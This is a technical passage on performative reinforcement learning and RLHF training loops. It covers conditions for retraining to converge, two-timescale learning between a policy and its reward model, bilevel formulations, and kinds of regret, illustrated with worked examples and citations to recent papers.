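This change of variables also solves a problem with averaging policies, since the average of two optimal policies can be bad. Suppose one optimal policy always goes to the left-hand room and another always goes to the right-hand room, and each would choose bad actions in the room it never enters. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that enters both rooms and chooses bad actions half the time. Averaging their occupancy measures is equivalent to tossing a coin at the start and following one policy throughout, which is still optimal. The optimal occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, and Mandal and colleagues use this to prove that a stable one exists whenever the environment has finite sensitivity.

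A stable policy can exist without retraining converging to it. A linear objective has no curvature, and retraining on the linear loss in the previous section jumped between two extremes forever. Mandal and colleagues subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the total reward, which penalises a policy for concentrating its visits on a few state–action pairs. This penalty supplies the strong convexity m that a contraction argument needs. Its weight λ plays the same role as the weight on the KL penalty, though the two penalties are different.

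### How much regularisation is enough

Let ε_r and ε_p be the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, so that changing d by one unit moves the reward table by at most ε_r and the transition table by at most ε_p. With S states, retraining converges from any start if

λ > 12·S^{3/2}·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most the right-hand side divided by λ.

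With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that don't respond to the learner, the condition requires λ above about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, while the penalty at that weight is at least 95,000 for every policy. A learner with this objective would mostly spread its visits evenly, and the reward would have little effect on its behavior.

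The large factors come from allowing the transitions to change. When P changes, so does the set of possible occupancy measures, but the proof for predictors compares two optima over the same set. Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the dual, which has one variable per state and no constraints that change. They show that the dual solutions change only slightly when the environment does, then translate the result back to the original problem. These steps introduce powers of S and of 1/(1 − γ).

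If the transitions are fixed, a more direct proof works. Completing the square shows that each retraining picks the possible d closest to r/λ. For any two points, the nearest points in a convex set are no further apart than the points themselves, so each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two starting points by at most ε_r/λ. Retraining therefore converges whenever λ > ε_r. In the example, this lowers the threshold for guaranteed convergence from 76,000 to 0.01. This is the contraction theorem with m = λ and L = 1.

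A similar argument covers the KL penalty. For a single prompt, measure the distance between two policies by Σ|π(y) − π′(y)|, which is 2 if they have no responses in common. Suppose that moving the policy by one unit changes no response's reward by more than ε. A KL penalty with weight λ is λ-strongly convex in this distance, so fully optimising against the current reward in each round converges if λ > ε. At λ = 0.0001, the weight in the iterated RLHF experiments of Wolf and colleagues, this condition requires every response's reward to change by less than 0.0002, even if the policy switches to entirely different responses.

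Regularisation also lowers the reward. In the general theorem, the limiting policy falls short of the best response to its own environment by at most an amount of order S^{3/2}(ε_r + S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by a million, while the largest possible total reward grows only tenfold. A separate bound on the shortfall from the performatively optimal policy is no more reassuring, although both bounds shrink to zero as the sensitivities do. With one prompt, fixed transitions and the quadratic penalty, the shortfall from the best response is at most λ/2, which is about ε_r/2 at the smallest λ that guarantees convergence.

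### The grid-world experiments

Experiments by Mandal and colleagues suggest that the general condition is far stricter than necessary. Their learner steers an actor across a grid towards a goal with a reward of 1. Most cells carry a penalty of 0.01, some carry 0.02 and hazards carry 0.5. Several other agents can override a move by majority, and each agent that intervenes receives a penalty of 0.05. Each of these agents plans on its own distorted copy of the grid, in which each ordinary or hazardous cell had a 30% chance of being randomly assigned a new type. The agents respond to the learner's policy, so they act as its changing environment, and a parameter β sets how sharply they respond.

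With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds of retraining, the loop at λ = 1 settled when the response was smooth enough but not at β = 200. With β held at 10, it settled only when λ was large enough, and larger values of λ made it settle faster. The theorem correctly predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. At γ = 0.9, even with a single state, it applies to λ = 1 only if 2ε_r + 5ε_p is below 1/120,000, and the agents in this grid almost certainly respond more strongly than that.

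### Environments that adjust gradually

In the results so far, the environment adjusts fully to each policy before the next retraining. A reward model may adjust only partly if developers fine-tune it from last round's weights instead of training it from scratch. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new rewards and transitions depend on both the old ones and the policy. Let κ be the carry-over, or dependence on the old environment, and ε the sensitivity to the policy. If κ is below 1 and the policy stays the same, the environment approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started.

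Rank and colleagues compare three schemes. Repeated retraining updates the policy every round. Delayed retraining keeps the same policy for k rounds and then trains on data from the last one, when the environment has nearly settled. Mixed delayed retraining also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, taking v times as many samples from each round as from the one before. The table evaluates the leading factors of their finite-sample bounds at κ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, v = 1.2 and a tolerance of 0.1.

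| Scheme | Regularisation needed (delayed = 1) | Retrainings | Samples per deployment at equal λ (delayed = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9 | 242 | 10,000 |
| Delayed | 1 | 211 | 1 |
| Mixed delayed | 1 | 211 | about 1/6 |

Waiting lowers the required regularisation because the bound then depends on ε rather than on κ, and in this example the environment depends weakly on the policy but strongly on its own past. If the learner can observe the environment exactly, waiting reduces the number of retrainings much more, from 119 with repeated retraining to 6 with delayed retraining. But if the environment moves by at most one unit per round, those 6 retrainings are 44 rounds apart and take 264 rounds in all. Delay is therefore useful when retraining takes many resources and deployment takes few.

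In a two-agent version of the grid world, the second agent moved a fraction w of the way to its new response each round. Mixed delayed retraining, with k = 3, was the fastest method to settle at w = 0.15, 0.5 and 0.95. At w = 0.95 the environment has almost no memory, so waiting should bring little benefit. Rank and colleagues attribute the result there to the larger number of samples behind each update, which reduces noise. The experiments support the method more than the theorem, because the theorem requires v to exceed 1/κ, which is 2 at w = 0.5, and the runs used v = 1.1.

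Wolf and colleagues pooled data from different policies, whereas the mixed scheme pools only rounds in which the same policy was running.

### A reward equal to the policy's own probability

Retraining can converge reliably to a policy that earns little. Suppose there is one state with four actions, and the reward for each action is the probability that the policy takes it. Under the uniform policy, every action has a reward of ¼, so the policy earns ¼ per step and no other policy would earn more under the same rewards. Retraining that starts there can therefore stay there. A policy that always takes the same action earns 1 per step and is also stable. So is any policy that divides its probability equally among some of the actions, which makes 15 stable policies in all.

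An entropy bonus, which is a KL penalty with the uniform policy as reference, can leave retraining with only one possible limit, and that limit can score worse than another policy. The probabilities that two policies give any single action differ by at most half the distance between the policies, so ε is ½ and the KL condition guarantees convergence for every λ above ½. The limit must be the uniform policy, since that is always stable here. At λ = 0.55, retraining reaches it from any start, even though a policy that takes one action 87% of the time scores higher, at 1.05 against 1.01 with the bonus included and 0.76 against 0.25 without it.

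The reward comes from a simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025). The paper proposes an algorithm that seeks the optimum directly. Starting from the current policy π, the algorithm picks a random direction u, which raises some action probabilities and lowers others. It deploys π + δu and π − δu for a small δ, lets the environment respond to each, and compares the total rewards. It averages these comparisons over many directions to estimate the full gradient, including the policy's effect on rewards and transitions. It then takes a small step towards the policy that, in each state, puts nearly all its probability on the action with the highest estimated gradient. This is a Frank–Wolfe method, and it needs no formula for the environment's response.

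The proof that it finds the optimum assumes a smooth environment, in which the rewards and transitions change gradually and so do their derivatives. Every policy must also visit every state sufficiently often, and the entropy bonus must outweigh the environment's response. Under these conditions, a policy is optimal if following the full gradient brings no improvement. The number of evaluations grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error allowed, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

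The simulation had five states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, and the transitions depended on the policy too. Both methods started at the uniform policy. Retraining never left it, while the new algorithm found policies with higher value, with and without the entropy bonus.

The theorem does not cover this success. The four actions are interchangeable at the uniform policy, so the full gradient is the same for each of them, and if the theorem applied, the uniform policy would already be optimal. With its constants, Chen and Huang's condition would require λ to be above 20,000. Their algorithm can leave the uniform policy because each step goes a hundredth of the way towards a nearly deterministic policy, however small the estimated gradient is.

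It also needs many evaluations. A run with 1,000 directions in each of 401 iterations took 802,000, which is feasible when the environment is a formula but would be impractical if developers had to retrain a reward model for each one. The optimum also has little value here, because the actions differ only in how often the policy takes them, and the best policy is the most repetitive one.

### Stability without smoothness

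All these theorems assume that the environment responds smoothly to the learner, which rules out jumps like the one the padding penalty caused in the previous section. For predictors, Farina and Perdomo settled for a stable mixture in such cases. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that in reinforcement learning a stable mixture may not exist if the transitions respond to the learner, but that one always exists if only the rewards do.

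He distinguishes two kinds of stability for a mixture of policies. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would earn more reward on average in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability also compares the mixture with a single challenger, but it weights each change of action by how often the deployed policies reach the state where the change occurs, not by how often the challenger would reach it. For a mixture of one policy, local stability means that small changes to the policy bring no first-order gain if the environment stays fixed.

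A two-stage version of the main example shows the difference. At each stage the policy picks action 1 or 2. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 ends the run. In environment B, the reverse is true. Only runs that survive both stages earn any reward, and the policy always faces the environment in which it is less likely to survive.

An equal mixture of two nearly uniform policies, one leaning slightly towards each action, makes each environment occur half the time. About a quarter of runs survive. Switching to action 1 at one stage gains as much in A as it loses in B, so the mixture is locally stable to any desired accuracy. But always taking action 1 lets every run survive in A and none in B, so half survive overall. Mandal proves that for every mixture, some single policy improves on it by at least a sixteenth of the value of certain survival.

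Local stability requires no assumption about how the environment responds. Mandal achieves it with Hedge, an algorithm that raises each action's probability by a factor exponential in how well the action currently does. After T rounds, an equal mixture of all the policies has a local gap (the most a challenger could gain) of at most √(S·ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)², where A is now the number of actions. The proof is a regret argument of the kind a later section covers.

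For global stability, Mandal requires only that the transitions stay within some distance ε_P of a fixed reference, and they may jump about freely within that range. A slightly different version of Hedge then guarantees a gap of at most

√(ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)² + γ·ε_P/(1 − γ)³.

The second term does not shrink as the algorithm runs longer. Some floor is unavoidable, since the two-stage example has one of order ε_P² for every mixture. Mandal also proves a lower bound of order ε_P, but only for learners with a limited number of trajectories, so more data might lower the floor.

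If only the reward responds, ε_P is zero and the floor disappears. With one response per episode, local and global stability coincide, and the gap is at most √(ln A/(2T)) for rewards between 0 and 1, even if the rewards jump. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is less than 0.01. The theorem assumes that the environment responds to whichever policy the mixture draws. It doesn't apply if developers fit a single reward model to the pooled output of all the policies, because the environment then responds to the mixture as a whole.

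### From tables to language models

Transitions stay fixed in most language-model training, even if each token counts as a separate action, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Conversations over several turns can be an exception, because the user's replies are part of the transitions and users may adapt to the model. If they do, the harsher conditions apply again. All the theorems in this section include fixed transitions as a special case, and the guarantees for retraining and for mixtures are much stronger in that case.

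The table of states and actions is a more serious limitation. Mandal's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, but if each action is a 100-token response from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln A is about 1,150, and reducing the gap to 0.1 takes about 58,000 rounds. The reward has to adjust to the learner again in each round, and the exact form of the algorithm also needs the current reward of every possible response.

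A neural network doesn't have a separate entry for each prompt and response, so changing its behaviour on one prompt changes it on others. The policies it can represent generally don't form a convex set, so the nearest-point argument for λ > ε_r fails. Mandal and colleagues warn that with function approximation, as in a neural network, a stable policy might not exist. But Chen and Huang cite 2024 work by Mandal and Radanovic that proves convergence for linear Markov decision processes. These can have very many states, but their rewards and transitions are linear in known features, which is not the case for a language model.

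Learning from samples adds a coverage requirement. Mandal and colleagues' finite-sample theorem assumes that, in every state, the best policy for the current environment is at most B times as likely as the deployed policy to take any given action. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as B². If the current policy writes a response once in 10,000 attempts and the retrained policy writes it almost every time, B is close to 10,000 and B² is about 100 million. The KL penalty reduces B by keeping successive policies close together, but only if λ is large compared with the differences in reward.

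## Should the policy or its reward model learn faster?

The faster learner should be the one that would converge if the other were held fixed. A reward model usually meets this condition more easily than a policy, because when the policy is fixed, the reward model only has to fit a fixed distribution of labels. A policy trained on a fixed reward may keep increasing that reward indefinitely.

In most of the theorems so far, one side finishes adjusting, or nearly finishes, before the other moves. Many training loops instead alternate between small steps on the policy and small steps on the reward model. Stochastic approximation is a way of solving an equation by taking small steps based on noisy measurements of it. Its two-timescale version covers these loops when one learner's steps are much smaller than the other's.

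### Borkar's theorem

The theory starts with Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*. Let the policy θ be slow and the reward model φ fast:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t · (f(θ_t, φ_t) + noise)

φ_{t+1} = φ_t + β_t · (g(θ_t, φ_t) + noise)

Here f is the direction in which the policy steps, usually the gradient of its reward, and g is the direction in which the reward model steps, usually downhill on its loss. The noise comes from sampling and averages to zero. Both f and g must change at most in proportion to their arguments. The theorem then has four conditions:

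1. The step sizes α_t and β_t each have an infinite sum, their squares have finite sums, and α_t/β_t tends to zero.
2. For every frozen θ, the differential equation φ' = g(θ, φ) has a single equilibrium φ*(θ), and every starting point leads to it. This equilibrium also changes at most in proportion to θ.
3. The equation θ' = f(θ, φ*(θ)), in which the reward model has always adapted already, has a single equilibrium θ* that every starting point leads to.
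4. The parameters stay bounded throughout training.

Under these conditions, the pair (θ_t, φ_t) converges to (θ*, φ*(θ*)) with probability one. The theorem does not depend on which learner is the policy, so swapping the roles gives a theorem about a fast policy and a slow reward model.

The step sizes α_t = 1/t and β_t = 1/t^{2/3} satisfy the first condition. Their infinite sums let each learner move any distance from its starting point, and their finite sums of squares limit the total effect of the noise. The policy's step size is a tenth of the reward model's at iteration 1,000 and a hundredth at iteration one million.

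The proof treats each step size as an interval of time. As a learner takes ever smaller steps in the direction f, it behaves more and more like a solution of the differential equation θ' = f, and future noise has less and less effect. But time advances at different rates for the two learners. With the step sizes above, the policy needs about 1,700 steps after step 1,000 to cover one unit of its own time, while the reward model covers about 12 units in those same steps. Starting from step one million, the reward model covers about 119 units while the policy covers one.

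The policy barely changes while the reward model learns, so the second condition brings φ close to φ*(θ). The reward model then stays close to φ*(θ) as the policy learns, so we can substitute φ*(θ) for φ in f, and the third condition brings θ to θ*. Borkar writes this limit as a singular differential equation, in which the fast learner's equation is εφ' = g(θ, φ) and ε shrinks to zero.

Boundedness is an awkward assumption because it concerns the whole run, which nobody can check in advance. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) calls it a nontrivial requirement and notes that for a long time there was no known way to verify it. In *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Vidyasagar (2026) proves boundedness instead of assuming it, but makes stronger assumptions about the two differential equations. Each must have a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that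 falls at a rate proportional to the squared distance from equilibrium. His theorem also allows noise that is biased or grows over time, within limits. The allowance for bias matters for reward models because a gradient computed from a policy that is still changing is generally biased.

### A loop that needs a fast reward model

Suppose that θ measures how much the policy pads its answers, compared with some neutral amount, and φ measures how heavily the reward model penalises padding. The policy receives ½θ² − 2θφ and climbs the gradient of that expression in θ. The reward model moves φ towards θ. In continuous time,

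θ' = k(θ − 2φ)

φ' = θ − φ,

where k is the policy's speed relative to the reward model's. The only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0.

A linear system of two variables settles exactly when the sum of its diagonal coefficients is negative and its determinant is positive. Here the diagonal coefficients are k and −1, so their sum is k − 1, and the determinant is −k + 2k = k. The loop therefore settles exactly when k is below 1, that is, when the reward model learns faster than the policy. In each case below, the pair (θ, φ) circles the equilibrium, and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks, stays constant or grows.

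| Relative speed k | Eigenvalues | Time for one full turn | Distance is multiplied each turn by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.66i | 9.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | ±i | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | 4.7 | 10.7 |

Borkar's conditions explain the difference. If the reward model is fast, we can treat θ as fixed while φ adapts. The equation φ' = θ − φ then brings φ to θ from any starting point, so φ*(θ) = θ. Substituting this into the policy's equation gives θ' = k(θ − 2θ) = −kθ, so θ goes to zero and both conditions hold.

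If the policy learns faster, we instead treat φ as fixed. The equation θ' = k(θ − 2φ) then has exactly one equilibrium, θ = 2φ, but it minimizes the policy's reward, and gradient ascent moves away from it on either side. The stability assumption therefore fails. The other condition fails too, because even if something held the policy at θ = 2φ, the reward model would follow φ' = 2φ − φ = φ, and φ would grow without limit.

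The fast reward model keeps the policy at zero padding. If φ were fixed at zero, more padding would always earn more reward, so the policy would move away from zero. It returns only because the penalty rises faster than the padding does. Vidyasagar points to the same structure in actor–critic methods, where a policy (the actor) learns from a second network (the critic) that estimates future reward. The pair can be unstable when both learn at the same speed, but it settles when one learns fast enough.

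With a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the loop can settle whether the policy or the reward model learns faster. Subtracting ¾θ² from the policy's reward, as a stand-in for a KL penalty, changes the policy's equation to θ' = k(−½θ − 2φ). The diagonal sum is then −k/2 − 1, which is always negative, and the determinant is 2.5k, which is always positive, so the loop settles at every speed ratio.

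The two learners do not settle, though, if they take turns and each optimises fully. The best response to a given φ is θ = −4φ, and the reward model then sets φ = θ, so every round multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by −4. This full alternation is the repeated retraining of the earlier sections, and it overcorrects here just as the answer-length loop did when labellers tired of long answers. Timescale separation avoids the overcorrection because one of the learners changes only gradually.

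### A slow learner is not a leader

In game theory, a leader takes the follower's best response into account when choosing. A slow policy generally does not end up where a leader would, even though the reward model it faces has already responded to it. The policy follows the gradient of its reward with φ held fixed, and it stops where that partial gradient is zero.

Suppose that padding also has a direct benefit, so that the policy receives J(θ, φ) = θ + ½θ² − 2θφ. The slow policy follows the gradient 1 + θ − 2φ. With φ = θ this is 1 − θ, so the policy settles at θ = 1, where it receives 1 + ½ − 2 = −0.5. A leader would substitute φ = θ into the reward before optimising. It would then maximise θ − 1.5θ², choose θ = 1/3 and receive 0.17. A policy that never padded would receive 0, which is also more than the slow policy receives. Slowing the policy further only makes it follow the path to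 θ = 1 more closely.

The missing piece is visible in the gradient formula of Hong, Wai and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*. Bilevel optimisation is the mathematics of leaders and followers, in which an outer problem contains the solution of an inner one. In the present notation, the leader's gradient is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ) · ∂J/∂φ.

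The myopic policy uses only ∂J/∂θ, which is 1 − θ in the example. The remaining term, which a later section examines as the steering term, is −2θ. Adding it gives 1 − 3θ, which is zero at θ = 1/3.

The extra term includes the response dφ*/dθ. When the follower minimises a loss g(θ, φ), where g now denotes the loss and not the step direction, this response depends on the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of g in φ. Hong and colleagues approximate that inverse with a series built from random samples, and the bias falls geometrically with the number of terms. Their outer learner is the leader because its update contains the response term. It moves slowly so that the inner learner stays near its optimum.

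The same distinction applies when the reward model learns slowly and the policy learns quickly. If the reward model takes gradient steps on the labels it currently receives, it moves toward a performatively stable point, whereas a leading reward model would move toward the performative optimum. In the biased-coin example, the stable point was 0.125 and the optimum was 0.167.

### Rates when the reward model is fast

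Borkar's theorem guarantees that the loop converges but doesn't give a rate. The setting in *Fast Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Gradient Method with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng and Doan, 2026) fits a myopic policy with a fast reward model well. Zeng and Doan assume that, once the fast learner has adapted, the slow learner's update direction is the gradient of some function h. They also assume that the fast learner moves towards φ*(θ) at a rate at least proportional to its distance from it, which for a reward model amounts to a strongly convex loss. The updates must be smooth and the samples must have bounded variance.

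The function h can differ from the policy's reward. In the example with a direct benefit, the slow policy in effect climbs θ − ½θ², but the reward it would receive after the reward model responds is θ − 1.5θ². A function that the slow policy climbs always exists when there is a single parameter, but with many parameters the adapted partial gradient may not be the gradient of any function. The policy can then circle even though the reward model has adapted perfectly.

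Noise in one learner disturbs the other, which slows the standard two-timescale updates. Zeng and Doan smooth both update directions with running averages before using them. With suitable constants, both learners can then use step sizes of order 1/k, where k now counts iterations, and the ratio of the step sizes no longer needs to shrink to zero.

The slower rate for the standard updates may be partly a limit of the proofs. Zeng and Doan cite work that gets 1/k from these updates when φ*(θ) is smoother than they assume, and Vidyasagar proves nearly 1/k for the same updates under his own stability assumptions.

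Hong and colleagues analyze the case where the leader learns more slowly than the follower. When the leader's objective is strongly convex, they use step sizes of order 1/k for the leader and 1/k^{2/3} for the follower. Convergence is slower for less well-behaved objectives. They apply their analysis to an actor–critic algorithm in which the critic learns quickly and the policy slowly. This resembles a slow policy with a fast reward model, but a critic estimates returns under a fixed reward function. Its updates correct errors in those estimates, whereas a reward model that follows the policy can change what the policy is rewarded for.

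### Rates when the policy is fast

Having the policy learn faster makes sense when the purpose of training is to find the right reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward under which an expert's demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. To judge a candidate reward, it has to know what the optimal policy for that reward would do. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) avoids solving for that policy from scratch each time. Each round of its algorithm improves the policy once, then adjusts the reward once to make the expert's actions more likely.

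The reward's gradient is the average gradient of r_φ along the expert's trajectories, minus the average along trajectories of the optimal policy for r_φ. The algorithm therefore raises the reward for what the expert does and lowers it for what the policy does, and it stops when the two averages match. The formula gives the full gradient of the expert's likelihood, including the effect of φ on the optimal policy, even though it has no explicit response term, so the slow reward learner here is a leader.

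In practice the current policy stands in for the optimal one, and the proof has to bound the resulting error. Each policy update multiplies the gap to the optimum by at most the discount factor γ, while each reward update moves the optimum by some small amount d:

gap in this round ≤ γ · (gap in the last round) + d.

The gap settles at no more than d/(1 − γ), which is 10d when γ = 0.9. Smaller reward steps reduce d, so the policy tracks its moving target more closely. Over K rounds, the algorithm uses reward steps proportional to 1/√K, which balances tracking errors against slow progress. When each episode is a single response, the lag disappears in theory, because the optimal policy for a reward then has the exact exponential formula given in the first section. A language model cannot use this formula directly, because the normalising sum runs over all possible responses.

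The theorem assumes that the distribution of visited states settles quickly under every policy, and that the reward function and its gradient change smoothly with φ. The algorithm then finds a point where the likelihood's gradient is zero, and this point is globally optimal if the reward is linear in φ. On five simulated robots, with one expert trajectory each, the version whose reward depends on both states and actions reached between 80% and 98% of the expert's score. The loop is also helped considerably by having fixed demonstrations, whereas in RLHF the preference labels are attached to responses that the policy writes.

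*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) models RLHF as a bilevel problem of this kind, in which the leader designs a reward and the follower is a policy that optimises it. Hong and colleagues' method does not apply here because total reward is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, so the formula for the follower's response may be undefined. Shen and colleagues replace the requirement that the policy be optimal with a penalty on how far it falls short. Their algorithm brings the policy close to optimal in an inner loop before each update of the reward.

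*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty but updates everything in a single loop. The reward model updates slowest, the policy faster, and the estimate of future reward that guides the policy fastest. In RLHF, the leader's objective is the reward model's loss on preference pairs written by the optimal policy for that same reward model. If we treat the reward model as a predictor, this loss is the performative risk, so training can lower it partly by steering which pairs the policy writes.

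Their guarantee assumes an entropy bonus, and the convergence rate depends heavily on whether that bonus stays fixed. A fixed bonus gives the policy's problem enough curvature for a reasonable rate, but the algorithm then solves the problem with the bonus included. Letting the bonus fade recovers the original problem but also removes the curvature that the proof relies on. The analysis also assumes a separate parameter for every state–action pair, sufficient exploration, an invertible matrix of second derivatives, and transitions that the reward does not affect. An experiment that trains a small language model to write cheerful tweets uses the same method but does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

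The table gives the rate at which each method's error falls, as a power of the number of iterations, k, and what achieving that rate requires. The methods use different measures of error, so the rows show how each method scales but not which is best.

| Result | Slow learner | Error measured | Rate | Extra iterations for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Doan, standard updates | Policy | Squared distance from θ* | k^(−2/3) | 32 times |
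| Zeng and Doan, averaged updates | Policy | Squared distance from θ* | k^(−1) | 10 times |
| Hong and colleagues, actor–critic | Policy | Shortfall in total reward | k^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Zeng, Garcia and colleagues | Reward | Squared gradient | k^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, fixed bonus | Reward | Squared gradient | k^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, fading bonus | Reward | Squared gradient | k^(−1/10) | 10 billion times |

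Zeng and Doan's figures are for a strongly convex h. A squared gradient near zero shows only that the slow learner has almost stopped, which can happen at a poor solution.

### How often to refit the reward model

Experiments with language models usually vary how long developers train the policy before refitting the reward model, and their results differ on the best interval. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect preference labels once, on responses from the initial policy. They reuse these labels at each refit but give more weight to response pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. They train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard gradient method.

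On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, two refits, 100,000 training samples apart, produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time. Ordinary PPO with the same number of samples did so 62.9% of the time. A larger reward model judged the summaries in place of humans. The paper also compares intervals of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 samples between refits, using a single random seed. Longer intervals gave a higher final score and a better score for a given distance from the initial policy.

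Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the reason is a third learner, the value function. PPO uses this network to predict how much reward the policy will get, and so to tell better responses from worse ones. They reset it at every refit because its predictions concern the old reward. For a while afterwards, its predictions are poor and so are the policy's updates. With short intervals between refits, these poor updates make up more of the policy's training. If this explanation is right, the result fits two-timescale theory, because the value function should be the fastest learner but has fallen behind. The result would then provide little evidence about how fast the reward model should learn.

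Each refit also changes the KL penalty, which then measures distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a separate single-seed comparison, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method with two refits reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also raise the new weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that is a million times as likely under the current policy counts at most about 1.4% more. The reward model in these runs therefore probably responded only weakly to the policy.

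Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) got better results with much more frequent updates in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their Google DeepMind system, built on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, updates both the policy and the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. It used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match a conventional pipeline trained on 200,000. They also describe a version that retrains both models from their starting points after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. They say that shortening this period improves performance but multiplies the computation required, until incremental updates become the practical choice.

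Shorter intervals have an advantage in this system that they lacked in the summarisation experiments, because every batch brings new labels on the current policy's responses. There is also no value function to reset. The full system also models its uncertainty about the reward and uses it to choose which responses to compare, so the tenfold saving in labels can't be attributed to update frequency alone. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels, so the labelling standard could not drift in response to the policy, as human labellers' standards might.

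Asghari and colleagues also report that earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then collapse. Reducing the learning rate only delayed the collapse and lowered performance. The differential equations predict this if the reduction slows both learners equally, because k stays the same and the learners follow the same path more slowly. In the padding loop at k = 2, halving both speeds would double the time per turn, but each turn would still multiply the distance by 10.7.

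They instead added a small positive constant ε to the weight that the policy's update gives each response. That weight is normally p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the other one. With the change, a response with p = 0.3 gets a weight of −0.2 + ε, so training pushes down losing responses slightly less than it pushes up winning ones. This prevented the collapse in their runs, which suggests that the instability came at least partly from the policy's update rule and that making either the policy or the reward model learn faster might not have cured it.

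### Where training departs from the assumptions

Borkar's theorem assumes step sizes that shrink to zero over an infinite run. Both language-model systems use AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the steps do not shrink with the gradients unless the developers also lower the learning rate. With a constant step size, the theorem's exact convergence is lost, and the learner ends up fluctuating around the equilibrium. In the padding loop with θ frozen, a reward model with step size 0.1 would fluctuate with a variance of about a nineteenth of the noise variance, and halving the step size would roughly halve that. This may be accurate enough for a finite run.

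The ratio of the two speeds is also hard to determine from a training script. The relevant speed is how quickly each learner approaches its own optimum, which depends on learning rates, gradient clipping and the shape of each loss as well as on the number of steps. Asghari and colleagues' system takes two policy steps for each reward-model step, but its policy may not be the faster learner. The policy is also penalised for moving away from a running average of its past parameters, which adds another, slower variable.

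Neural networks most plainly violate the assumption that the fast equilibrium is unique. The loss determines Bradley–Terry scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves it unchanged. Neither ambiguity affects which response scores higher, but others do. For example, two reward models can agree on every pair that the current policy is likely to write, yet rank its rarer responses differently. Then φ*(θ) is not a function of θ, and the slow equation θ' = f(θ, φ*(θ)) is not well defined. A fast reward model will still settle, but the reward that the policy optimizes next depends on the reward model's earlier parameters.

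## What do no-regret guarantees promise when the objective moves?

No-regret guarantees usually compare a learner with the best fixed choice under the rewards that occurred. Because this benchmark ignores how the rewards would have responded to different behaviour, low regret guarantees little about total reward. It is still useful for finding stable models, because the definition of stability also ignores that response.

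### Three kinds of regret

Let x_t be the learner's choice in round t, and let r_t(x₁, …, x_t) be its reward, which may depend on every earlier choice. Regret over T rounds is a benchmark total reward minus the learner's total reward.

| Regret | Benchmark total |
|---|---|
| External | max over y of Σ r_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) |
| Dynamic | Σ of max over y of r_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) |
| Policy | max over y of Σ r_t(y, …, y) |

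External regret compares the learner with the best fixed choice, and dynamic regret compares it with the best choice in each round. Both calculate the benchmark's rewards using the learner's actual history, whereas policy regret uses the history that the fixed choice would have produced.

Suppose a judge always scores a long answer 0.5. It scores a short answer 0.9 if the previous answer was also short, but 0.1 if the previous answer was long, because the short one then looks thin. A policy that chooses between them by coin toss averages 0.5. Its external regret is zero, because always choosing "short" against the same history would also have averaged 0.5 (0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half). Its dynamic regret is 0.2 per round, because choosing the better option each round against that history would have averaged 0.7 (0.9 after short answers and 0.5 after long ones). Its policy regret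 is 0.4 per round, because a policy that actually wrote only short answers would score 0.9 from the second round on.

A policy that writes only long answers has no external or dynamic regret, because switching to a short answer would earn it 0.1 instead of 0.5, but its policy regret is 0.4 per round.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines the converse, whether low policy regret implies low external regret. In general it doesn't. If a long answer after a short one earned 1, always writing short answers would still be the best fixed policy, but it would have an external regret of 0.1 per round.

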